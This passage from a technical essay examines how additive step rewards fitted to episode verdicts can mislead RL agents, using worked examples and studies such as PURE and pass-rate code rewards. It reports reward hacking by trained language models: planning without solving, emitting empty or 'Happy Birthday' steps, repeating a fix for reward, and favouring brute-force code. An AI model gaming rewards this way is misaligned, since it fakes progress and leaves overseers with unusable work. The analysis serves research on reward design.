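Now suppose both subtasks always succeed but use computing time, for which the learner is given exact penalties. The penalty is 0.1 for the first subtask and 0.6 for the second, on a scale where an accepted patch is worth 1. The agent that produced the data did each subtask with probability 0.5, independently of the other, so the fit gives each a credit of 0.5.

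| Subtasks done | Cost | Verdict minus cost | Credits minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap one only | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expensive one only | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The credits assign the correct value of 0.3 to the complete job, but 0.4 to the easier subtask alone. The agent therefore does only the easier subtask, for a true value of −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing.

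With additive rewards, the agent decides on each subtask separately and does it only if its credit exceeds its cost. For the engineer, the job is worth doing whenever the total cost is below 1. Credits of 0.3 for the cheap subtask and 0.7 for the expensive one would have led the agent to do both. The fit would have produced these credits if the earlier agent had done the cheap subtask 70% of the time and the expensive one 30% of the time. Whether the new agent finishes the job therefore depends on how often the earlier agent did each subtask.

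### One fix repeated ten times

The agent collects a step's reward every time it takes that step. Suppose the designer assigns a reward of 0.5 to each fix and 0 to skipping, and the state contains only the name of the open file. If a fix replaces the faulty line with the correct one, the agent can repeat it without breaking the code. Making the first fix ten times earns 5, while fixing both bugs once earns 1. The engineer rejects the patch that repeats the first fix because the second bug is still there.

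Each fix occurred at most once per episode in the original data, so the regression had no examples of repeated fixes and extended a straight line to higher counts. Adding verdicts on episodes with repeated fixes only partly solves the problem. Suppose the four ordinary kinds of patch are equally common, and the learner adds some episodes in which the agent makes the first fix ten times and never makes the second, all with verdict 0. If the learner refits the rewards for fixing and skipping each bug, the first fix earns −0.03 each time, so the agent has no reason to repeat it. But the second fix earns 0.78 each time, so the agent can repeat that one instead. Both credits are still 0.5, because the rewards for skipping have changed as well. Potential-based shaping, which rewards only net progress, avoids this particular problem.

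### Summed and minimum step scores in mathematics training

Language models trained on step scores can similarly learn to collect partial credit. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems and compared two ways of turning the same step scores into credit. They call their method PURE.

They first trained a process reward model from the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual solution steps as correct or incorrect. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, it reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 57.5. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 56.5, so the step scores were good by the standards of the time.

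Cheng and colleagues then trained three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. The reward came from the step scores alone, from correct final answers alone, or from step scores combined with correct answers for a tenth of the problems.

In the usual *sum-form* credit, each step gets its own score plus all later scores. In *min-form* credit, a step gets the lowest score in the solution if it comes at or before the worst step, w, and nothing if it comes after:

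$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

In practice, the method multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/τ), where τ is a temperature, and then adds the results as usual. The weights within a solution sum to 1. When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score.

One solution from their training runs has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Sum-form credit gives the planning steps 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gives every calculation step a negative value. Training on these values makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. If the model had stopped after the plan, its step scores would have added up to 2.71 instead of 2.54, so it would have scored higher by not attempting an answer. Min-form credit is negative for all nine steps and most negative at the first wrong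 one.

The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, sum-form | About 30 at step 80 |
| Step scores, min-form | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, sum-form, with answers for a tenth of the problems | About 30 at step 80 |
| Step scores, min-form, with answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

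Both sum-form runs collapsed at training step 25. The figures for min-form and for final answers come from the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model), which overstates them somewhat, but a run that collapses so early is of little use at any checkpoint. With step scores alone, min-form also improved the other two models, from 38.6 to 45.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 33.5 to 40.3 for the 1.5B model. Almost all of the lead of the best result, 53.3, over 49.3 comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, the two averages differ by 0.6 points.

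Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which models earned high step scores without solving problems:

- The model explained how it would solve the problem but never did the calculation.
- It wrote its whole solution as one very long step. This happened when the learner compared each step with the average step score of other attempts, which penalised solutions with more steps.
- It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so it can give a high score to an empty step without knowing that no solution will follow.

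Only the first of these comes from adding up the scores. The third also ended the min-form run. At training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same happened in every experiment that used min-form step scores alone. Min-form credit removed the incentive to plan without solving, but it could not correct wrong step scores.

### How far PURE tests partial credit

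The step scores in PURE came from a model trained on human labels for each step, not from a regression on whole-episode verdicts. The experiment is therefore evidence about adding step scores, but not about how well an additive fit estimates them.

Even as a test of adding, the comparison between sum-form and min-form mixes several effects. A sum can grow with the number of steps, whereas a minimum stays within the range of a single score. In the nine-step example, the largest credit was 2.54 under sum-form and 0.32 in absolute value under min-form, so the sum also produced much larger changes to the model. A run that used the average step score would have helped separate these effects, because an average still rewards good steps in a failed solution but does not grow with length.

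A test of the temperature comes fairly close to such a run. For the scores in the example, which range from −0.70 to 0.99, a temperature of 0.1 gives the lowest score more than 20 million times the weight of the highest. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is only about 5, so the result is much nearer to an average. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 1 for 230 steps, with correct answers for a tenth of the problems, and its average accuracy rose from 38.6 to 42.8. That is below the 45.6 they report for a temperature of 0.1, but a temperature of 0.01, which follows the minimum even more closely, also gave 42.8. Much of the collapse under sum-form may therefore have come from the size of the credits, and these runs don't show how much came from rewarding good steps in failed solutions.

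### Paying for the fraction of tests passed

Programming offers a more direct comparison, because a designer can run a set of tests on the finished program and reward either the fraction passed or only passing them all, without a learned scorer. The fraction is a sum that gives every test equal credit, so the example of nine certain subtasks applies to it directly. The agent can't get more reward by repeating a step, because the tests run once, on the final program.

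Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on programming problems with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Within each pair of runs, only the reward differed. The table shows the average of two benchmarks with 403 test problems in total. The columns for 16 attempts give the chance that at least one attempt passes every test.

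| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-tests reward | One attempt, fraction reward | 16 attempts, all-tests reward | 16 attempts, fraction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

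With GRPO on the first model, the fraction reward led clearly early in training, but the lead disappeared. With a single attempt, the final results are nearly equal in three of the four pairs. With 16 attempts, the fraction reward ends 1.7 to 2.3 points lower. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but they appear in all four pairs. This effect is much milder than the collapse in PURE. For 97% of the training problems, either both versions of the first model could solve the problem or neither could.

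This is partly because the version of GRPO in these experiments also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight attempts pass 90% of the tests and one passes all of them, the rescaled credits are the same as if the seven had earned 0, so partial credit has no effect on the update. It does have an effect when a group contains at least three different rewards. If one attempt passes everything, four pass 90% and three pass 10%, the average is 0.61, and the four programs that pass 90% get positive credit even though they failed. Li and colleagues found at least three different rewards in 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal.

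They also found that the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while another program used the right approach but passed fewer because of a small error, so the fraction reward favoured the brute-force program. On 392 problems, they had a language model compare failed programs with a correct solution and label each program as either fixable with small changes or wrong in its basic approach. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, 36.5% had a program with the wrong approach that passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, the reward encouraged at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one fixable program. These percentages are approximate because the labels are a model's judgements.

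The share of tests passed can also be a misleading measure of how much of a job is done. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe an agent that had to meet 20 requirements and missed one, because it defined two functions in the wrong place. It still passed 121 of 137 tests, so a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would have given 0.88 to an unacceptable program. In their trial of an untrained coding agent on one benchmark, the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

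Some rewards give credit for even earlier signs of progress. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without error, and 0.6 if it prints anything, even if it passes no test. A program that just prints one word therefore gets 0.6, while a real attempt that succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 0.56. *RefineRL* (2026) instead reduces partial credit by squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. Passing nine of ten then gets 0.81 instead of 0.9, so an agent would still choose a certain nine of ten over an 80% chance of full success, but no longer over an 85% chance.

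### Rubrics and other sums of separate scores

The same choice arises when a judge checks a written answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares two rewards for training the language model Llama 4 Maverick. The base model scored 51.4 on a benchmark where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Training with a reward for meeting all the criteria raised the score to 58.1, while a reward for the fraction met raised it to 53.6.

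The fraction reward did better than the strict reward on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 against 56.4. On complex single instructions, it scored only 49.8, below the untrained model's 60.7. A mixture of the two rewards has a reported average of 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8, which would put it last. The strict reward has a fairly large overall advantage, but the evidence does not establish whether the fraction reward or the mixture is better.

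A gate keeps partial credit for some criteria while making others compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted scores but sets the total to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Without the gate, a good result on optional criteria could make up for an essential failure. For programming tasks, Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of new requirements met, or to zero if the program breaks any existing feature that the tests protect. A run that meets 3 of 12 requirements and passes every test of existing behaviour earns 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but fails one of those tests earns 0.

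When scores are summed, a high score on one part of an agent's work can also offset a failure on another. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call software tools and then write a summary for the user. If the learner adds the score for the calls to the score for the summary, a good summary can reinforce a wrong tool call. The paper compares this with a version that applies each score only to its own part, using the same data, reward functions and starting model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, separating the scores raised success on held-out tasks by 2.5 points, to 79.1%, and by 9.2 points on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. This supports separating the scores but not an all-or-nothing reward, since the separated version doesn't require both parts to be right.

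An earlier result from robotics also favours limiting the rewards an agent can accumulate. For tasks with several stages, *DrS* (2024) combines a fixed reward for the stage reached with a learned score for progress in the current stage. Simply summing the learned scores for all stages performed significantly worse.

### Learning when full success is rare

An all-or-nothing reward has a serious weakness of its own, which is that GRPO often learns nothing from a group. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, all G attempts in a group earn the same reward with probability

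$$q^G+(1-q)^G$$

For groups of eight, Mehta and colleagues calculate that 43% give no signal when the success rate q is 0.1, and 66% when it is 0.05. The problem is worse when success requires completing ten independent subtasks. If the agent completes each subtask with probability 0.5, 99% of groups give no signal. At 0.7 the figure is 80%, and at 0.9 it is 3%. Partial credit is therefore most useful early in training, when the agent almost never completes the whole task.

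Several experiments support this. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), most groups gave no useful signal under a reward of 0 or 1, and a summed rubric reward had the best results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, used their gated fraction reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 of the company's tasks. The model improved on all six benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. But they compared the model before and after training, so the gain may come from the tasks rather than from partial credit.

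In PURE, models trained with min-form step scores matched the MATH-500 accuracy of models trained on final answers with about 30% as many training steps. This supports scoring individual steps but not summing the scores, because the sum-form runs collapsed.

The clearest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a small programming language for sorting robots by coloured tape, so that no model could have seen solutions to its puzzles. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. As expected, training it with a reward given only for passing every test then made no progress. When the reward was instead the fraction of tests passed, that fraction rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

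Sun and colleagues succeeded by combining the two rewards, training first on the fraction reward and then switching to the all-tests reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all the tests. Then the rate rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved nearly all the puzzles. Training on the fraction reward had brought the model to the point where it sometimes passed every test, and training on the all-tests reward then made it do so consistently. On a harder family of puzzles, the first stage never produced a program that passed every test, so the method failed.

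Li and colleagues tried the same order, with the fraction reward for the first 256 of 768 steps, and found no clear gain over the all-tests reward alone. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the problems, so they had successes to learn from under the all-tests reward at the start, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had none. A designer can check which case applies by sampling a few hundred attempts before training.

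This defence of partial credit applies less well to step rewards fitted to verdicts. Test results and human step labels add information that the final verdict lacks, but a regression's only feedback is the verdicts. If every recorded episode failed, the verdicts are all 0 and the penalised fit gives every step a reward of 0. The regression becomes useful once the data contain a few successes, because the learner can then use what those successes have in common to assign step rewards in new groups where every attempt fails.

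## Verdicts that depend on the order or consistency of steps

When a task has several required subtasks, an additive fit can give too much credit for partial work, but the complete run still gets the highest total as long as every credit is positive. If the verdict depends on the order of the steps, however, there may be no step rewards that rank the accepted run above every rejected one.

### Equal counts, equal totals

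In the database job from the first section, the engineer accepts a backup (A) followed by a conversion (B) and rejects the reverse order. If the state does not show what the agent has already done, AB and BA have the same count vector, so they get the same total under any step rewards. More data or a larger neural network won't help, because any function of the state and action alone gives A and B the same rewards in both runs.

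For runs with the same count vector, the best prediction is their average verdict. If the engineer accepts a share q of these runs, the mean squared error on them is at least q(1−q), which is 0.25 when the two orders are equally common. The error disappears if the agent always uses the correct order, but the fit then also gives the reversed run a total of 1.

Many learning algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. This can break the tie between AB and BA, but it doesn't make AB the best run. If a backup earns more than a conversion, AA earns more than AB because its second step has a higher reward. If a conversion earns more, BB earns more than AB because its first step has a higher reward. If the two rewards are equal, all four runs tie.

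The argument assumes that the state doesn't show which steps came before. If the agent can see that the database is already in the new format, backing it up is a different step from backing up the original, and its fitted reward can be lower.

### A fit that favours converting twice

Suppose every run has exactly two steps, and at each one the data-collecting policy chooses A with probability p, independently of the other step. The engineer accepts only AB. Let k be the number of backups in a run. The fitted total is a straight line in k, with slope r(A) − r(B), which is the advantage of a backup over a conversion. The usual formula for a regression slope gives

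$$r(A)-r(B)=\frac{E[kV]-E[k]\,E[V]}{\mathrm{Var}(k)}=\frac{p(1-p)-2p\cdot p(1-p)}{2p(1-p)}=\frac{1-2p}{2}$$

The table shows the fitted totals for three data-collecting policies.

| Backup rate, p | Runs accepted | Advantage of A over B | Total for AA | Total for AB and BA | Total for BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

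When trained on the rewards in the first row, the agent converts the database twice and never backs it up. When trained on those in the last row, it backs the database up twice and never converts it. The engineer rejects both runs, although she accepted 16% of the runs in the data.

In the first row, 64% of the runs contain two backups and only 4% contain none. The fit therefore depends mostly on the difference between runs with two backups, which always fail, and runs with one, half of which succeed. This difference makes fewer backups look better, and the straight line extends the trend to runs with none.

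The fitted advantage gives the right direction for a small change. The acceptance rate is p(1−p), so an agent that makes backups 80% of the time would be accepted more often if it made slightly fewer. But the acceptance rate peaks at 25% when p is 0.5, and full optimisation lowers p to 0.

That 25% is also the most an agent can achieve if it sees neither the step number nor its past actions, even if it trains on the verdicts directly. The missing information limits the policy as well as the step rewards, because the agent has to use the same probabilities at both steps and so cannot reliably do A first and B second.

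### Adding the step number

A simple remedy here is to let the reward also depend on the step number, so that a backup can get a different reward at step 1 than at step 2. Let x₁ be 1 if the agent backs up at step 1, and x₂ be 1 if it converts at step 2. The verdict is then x₁x₂, the same conjunction as in the two-bug example. A backup at step 1 gets a credit of 1 − p, the rate of conversion at step 2, and a conversion at step 2 gets p, the rate of backup at step 1.

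Both credits are positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so AB has the highest total. For p = 0.8, the totals are 0.84 for AB, 0.64 for BB, 0.04 for AA and −0.16 for BA. The fit still gives a high total to BB, as it does to other partial work, but an agent that also sees the step number will now choose AB if both steps carry no penalty and are certain to succeed.

Indexing by time multiplies the number of values to learn by the length of the episode. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 800 values instead of 40, and fewer examples for estimating each one. The method also works only to the extent that the step number reveals the history. If the agent makes its backup at step 3 in some runs and step 7 in others, a conversion at step 5 is right only in the runs with the earlier backup, but a time-indexed reward gives it the same value in all of them.

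### Two choices that must match

In the date-format job, the engineer accepts either day-first or month-first dates as long as both modules use the same format. The state shows which module the agent is working on, so the two choices are already separate steps, and adding the step number changes nothing.

Suppose the data-collecting policy picks day-first with probability p₁ in the first module and, independently, with probability p₂ in the second. The modules match with probability p₂ if the first uses day-first and 1 − p₂ if it uses month-first. The credit for day-first in the first module is the difference, 2p₂ − 1. Likewise, the credit for day-first in the second module is 2p₁ − 1.

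With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, these credits are −0.2 and +0.2. An agent that maximises the fitted total therefore uses month-first in the first module and day-first in the second, a combination the engineer always rejects.

| First module, second module | Verdict | Share of episodes | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-first, day-first | 1 | 24% | 0.52 |
| Month-first, month-first | 1 | 24% | 0.52 |
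| Day-first, month-first | 0 | 36% | 0.32 |
| Month-first, day-first | 0 | 16% | 0.72 |

The engineer accepted 48% of the original patches. She would have accepted 60% if the agent had changed only the first module to month-first, and also 60% if it had changed only the second to day-first. Each credit correctly predicts the effect of making one change alone, but the agent makes both, and acceptance falls to zero.

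The fit doesn't cause this harm if the old policy usually made the same choice in both modules. If it used day-first at a rate of 0.6 in each, both credits are +0.2, so the new agent always uses day-first and the engineer accepts every patch. If both rates are exactly 0.5, both credits are zero, so the fit favors neither choice.

In the mismatched case, the fit explains only about 8% of the variance in the verdicts, which would give a designer some warning. But a low figure does not by itself show that the fit will mislead the agent. With rates of 0.6 and 0.6, the fit also explains about 8% of the variance, and the agent trained on it succeeds every time.

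### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, as the step rewards used here do, or also on the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of episodes. For each definition, the paper proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

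Their central example resembles the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An agent visits two states, has the same two actions in each, and must choose a different action in the second state than in the first. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, this becomes the date-format job.

The proof uses the rule about pairs of episodes from the first section. Together, the two acceptable episodes must have the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because the two pairs contain the same steps at the same positions. Abel and colleagues also show that no choice of environment dynamics makes the task expressible.

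In a larger example, a robot on a grid can pick any of four directions but must always move in the one it picks. If the state contains only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four one-direction policies strictly better than all others.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the same task and give a general condition. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward only if each state has its own list of good actions and the set contains every policy that picks from those lists. So if always going left and always going up are both optimal, going left in some places and up in others is optimal too. The condition also means that no Markov reward can have a random policy as its only optimum. This applies to the database job, where the best policy without memory chooses each action half the time.

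These results limit what any reward can do, whereas the mismatched dates came from the particular rewards that least squares produced. In the date-format job, a reward of 1 for day-first in each module would make the day-first patch the only best one, and the engineer would accept it. In general, Skalse and Abate find that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. But in the database job, no reward that is independent of the past and the step number can make AB the only best run.

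Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement: acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all have a higher value than the unacceptable ones. A verdict that accepts either of two repairs meets this requirement if the designer rewards both repairs, although a patch with both then scores higher than a patch with one. The XOR task fails even this weaker requirement.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. Sets whose policies differed more from each other were less likely to have one. These results show that the problem extends beyond a few contrived cases, but because the tasks were random, they don't measure how often real overseers have such requirements.

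The same paper offers an alternative to regression when the environment is known and finite. The designer writes each required comparison, such as "this policy must beat that one", as a linear inequality in the step rewards. A standard algorithm finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. If the designer names the day-first patch as the only target, the algorithm finds suitable rewards regardless of how the agent behaved in the past. But this method requires knowing which policies are acceptable, information that a learner with only a sample of verdicts usually lacks.

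### A richer state and what it requires

Bowling, Martin and colleagues, including Abel and Dabney, reply to these counterexamples in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). The reward hypothesis holds that we can express every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The paper sets out the conditions that preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true.

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over histories, which are full records of what an agent observed and did. To four standard axioms of rational choice they add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, placing the same step before two possible continuations multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. The earlier step can therefore shrink or remove the difference but never reverse it. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms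 if and only if some Markov reward and such a step-dependent discount represent them.

The date-format job violates the fifth axiom. Day-first is the better choice for the second module if the first module is day-first, but the worse choice if the first is month-first. No factor γ can account for this because the earlier step reverses the preference.

A step-dependent discount can handle the database job, which does not involve a reversal. For example, a backup can earn 1 and leave later rewards unchanged, while a conversion earns 2 and reduces all later rewards to zero. AB then earns 3, while AA, BA and BB earn 2 each, so the total is always the verdict plus 2. An additive fit cannot produce this solution, because it counts every step in full wherever it occurs. The discount works by recording only whether a conversion has already happened.

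Bowling and colleagues point to later work by Abel and others, in which a simple procedure removes the XOR counterexample by building a richer state. In the date-format job, adding the first module's format to the state at the second module would be enough. The reward for the second choice could then be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

This reply implies that the original state is not enough, and it leaves the designer to find out what the state should contain. Bowling and colleagues describe a general solution, in which the reward for each step is the change it makes in the value of the history so far. This works for any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms, but they note that it generally requires a complete memory of the history, and that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. For 20 yes-or-no choices, keeping the full history would bring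 back the 1,048,576 separate cases that the additive assumption was meant to avoid.

Even when adding one fact to the state would be enough, the result guarantees only that suitable rewards exist for the richer state. A learner that fits verdicts on the original state still gets the same misleading credits. Skalse and Abate observe that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markov reward, but leave open how much an agent can lose when such a reward only approximates the task. In both two-step jobs, the engineer can end up rejecting every run when the agent could have had every run accepted, which is the largest possible loss.

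### Experiments with keys, chargers and timers

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested the additive fit on tasks where a step's reward can depend on earlier steps. The learner received complete episodes with one score each and had to recover the reward for each step, which the researchers knew but withheld.

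Four of the five tasks take place on a small square map, where an agent has 100 steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone. The state contains only the agent's position.

- In Timer, each step in the treasure zone costs 1 point for the first 50 steps of the episode and earns 1 point afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed.
- In Key, the treasure pays nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
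- In Charger, time spent in a charging zone raises the amount that each later step in the treasure earns.

The fifth task, Lunar Lander, has episodes of up to 500 steps. A simulated spacecraft must land, spend 50 steps on the pad, take off again and hover.

A reward indexed by time could represent Timer and Moving exactly, because the position and step number together determine the reward. It could not represent Key or Charger exactly, because their rewards also depend on where the agent has been.

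The baseline was an additive fit. Early and colleagues trained a neural network to assign each step a reward from the state and action alone, minimising the squared error between the sum of those rewards and the episode's score. They compared it with three models built on an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory held only two numbers. The first model predicted the score so far, and its step rewards were the changes in that prediction. The second computed step rewards from its memory and added them up. The third did the same but also took the current step as a direct input.

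The table gives mean squared errors on new episodes for Key and Dial, a simpler test without an agent. In Dial, each step turns a hidden dial, and the step's reward is the dial's position multiplied by a visible number.

| Model | Key, episode score | Key, step reward | Dial, episode score | Dial, step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without memory | 7.76 | 0.011 | 5.49 | 0.954 |
| Memory, predicts the score so far | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.244 |
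| Memory, adds step rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.026 |
| Memory and direct view of the step, adds step rewards | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.022 |

The score in Key is the number of steps spent in the treasure zone while holding the key. The baseline's predictions are typically off by about 2.8 steps, compared with about 0.6 for the models with memory. Early and colleagues report that the baseline also predicted scores very poorly on the other four main tasks. It worked on a control test where each step showed everything relevant to its reward, so its failures come from the missing history rather than a general weakness of the network.

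On Key, the baseline's error per step looks small, partly because most steps have zero reward. If its errors at the 100 steps were unrelated and averaged zero, the error in the score would be about 1.1. The actual error is seven times as large, so the errors within an episode tend to have the same sign. We would expect this if the baseline gives the treasure zone one value regardless of the key, because it would then assign too much reward at every treasure step in episodes without the key and too little in episodes with it.

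Early and colleagues then trained agents on the step rewards from the three models with memory, and let each agent see the model's memory as part of its state. Judged by the true rewards, agents trained with the third model did best. They came closest to agents that trained on the true rewards and could see the true hidden information, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three models learned to stay on the pad, but only those using the third reliably learned to hover.

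Some agents trained on the true rewards but saw only the ordinary state, without the key, the charge or the time, and they performed poorly. Correct rewards were not enough because these agents could not tell which stage of the task they had reached. The same limit on the policy means that an agent without memory can succeed in only 25% of the database runs.

These experiments are good evidence that an additive fit predicts history-dependent scores badly. They do not show what an agent would do with the fitted rewards, because Early and colleagues trained no agents on the baseline. In Key, such an agent would probably go to whichever zone had the higher fitted reward per step. If that was the treasure zone, the agent might never collect the key.

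The labels were also more informative than an engineer's verdicts, because a program calculated them from the true rewards and gave detailed scores instead of a yes or no. To imitate unreliable labels, Early and colleagues swapped some of them between episodes on the four map tasks. In nearly every comparison, they had to swap at least 30% before the third model did as badly as the baseline did with perfect labels. The Lunar Lander errors are less certain because the team averaged only the best five of ten models. They chose those five by comparing the models' step rewards with the true ones, which a designer who has only verdicts cannot do.

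### Later work on history-dependent rewards

Two years before these experiments, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggested that tasks with history-dependent rewards may be more common than tasks without them. Several later methods drop the assumption that a step's value depends only on the current state and action.

*PrefMMT* (2024) learns from people's choices between pairs of episodes. It still sums the step rewards but lets each one depend on the steps before it. *RLAF* (2025) learns from comparisons made by a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks the stage a task has reached. The paper proves that the method finds a nearly optimal policy for order-dependent goals if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores sufficiently. It also reports good results on grid and continuous tasks. But the designer must already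 know which order is correct to write the automaton.

Other work avoids the sum. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) improves a policy directly from comparisons of whole episodes, and its analysis does not require an episode's value to be a sum of step rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the overseer gives each episode one of several grades, and the learner predicts the grade from features of the whole episode. If those features include whether the backup came before the conversion, the learner can distinguish AB from BA. The best policy may still need memory of its earlier actions, as in the logistic model of Chatterji and colleagues.

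## When the fitted rewards change the best policy

Distorted step rewards do no harm if the policy with the highest total fitted reward is one the overseer would also choose. This holds for a job with several required subtasks if each subtask earns positive credit, however small, doing one brings no penalty and does not interfere with the others, and the agent cannot earn extra reward by repeating a step.

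If the old agent did the subtasks independently, every credit is positive. With two required subtasks, both credits are positive whenever the data contain all four kinds of patch. With three, a required subtask can get a negative credit if the old agent didn't do the subtasks independently.

Suppose the engineer requires repairs to a shared library and to two programs that use it. The old agent repairs the library whenever it repairs at least one of the programs, and otherwise repairs nothing. The engineer rejects runs that repair the library and one program, so the credits for those two repairs must add up to 0. She accepts runs with all three repairs, so the three credits must add up to 1. The only solution is −1 for the library and +1 for each program. These credits fit every recorded verdict exactly, but an agent trained on them repairs both programs and leaves the library broken. Its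 run has a fitted sum of 2, but the engineer rejects it, so the verdict is 0.

### A cost of 0.3 per subtask

When subtasks carry a penalty, which policy looks best can depend on the data. In the two-bug example, if each fix carries a penalty of 0.3 and an accepted patch is worth 1, fixing both bugs is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the best the agent can do.

If the old agent fixed each bug independently at a rate of 0.1, each fix gets a credit of 0.1. That is less than the 0.3 cost of a fix, so the new agent fixes neither bug and earns 0. If the old rate was 0.5, each fix gets a credit of 0.5, and the new agent fixes both. The engineer's rule and the costs are the same in both cases. The new agent's choice changes at an old rate of 0.3, where the credit equals the cost.

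Collecting new data does not correct the first agent. If it still explores by trying each fix in 5% of episodes, the next fit gives each fix a credit of 0.05, and the agent again chooses to fix neither bug. The second agent, with the same amount of exploration, fixes each bug in 95% of episodes. Its next credits are 0.95, so it continues to fix both.

The fit is only part of the reason the first agent fails. If the agent fixes both bugs at the same rate p, its expected value is p² − 0.6p, which falls from 0 to −0.09 as p rises to 0.3, then climbs to 0.4 at p = 1. At p = 0.1, fixing bugs slightly more often lowers the expected value, so an agent that trained directly on the verdicts in small steps would also stop fixing bugs.

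### Jobs for which any data give the right answer

For some jobs, the fit leads to the best policy whatever the mix of episodes. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an exact condition for this in linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and predicts each arm's average reward as a weighted sum of known features. Here, each kind of patch is an arm, with its count vector as the features.

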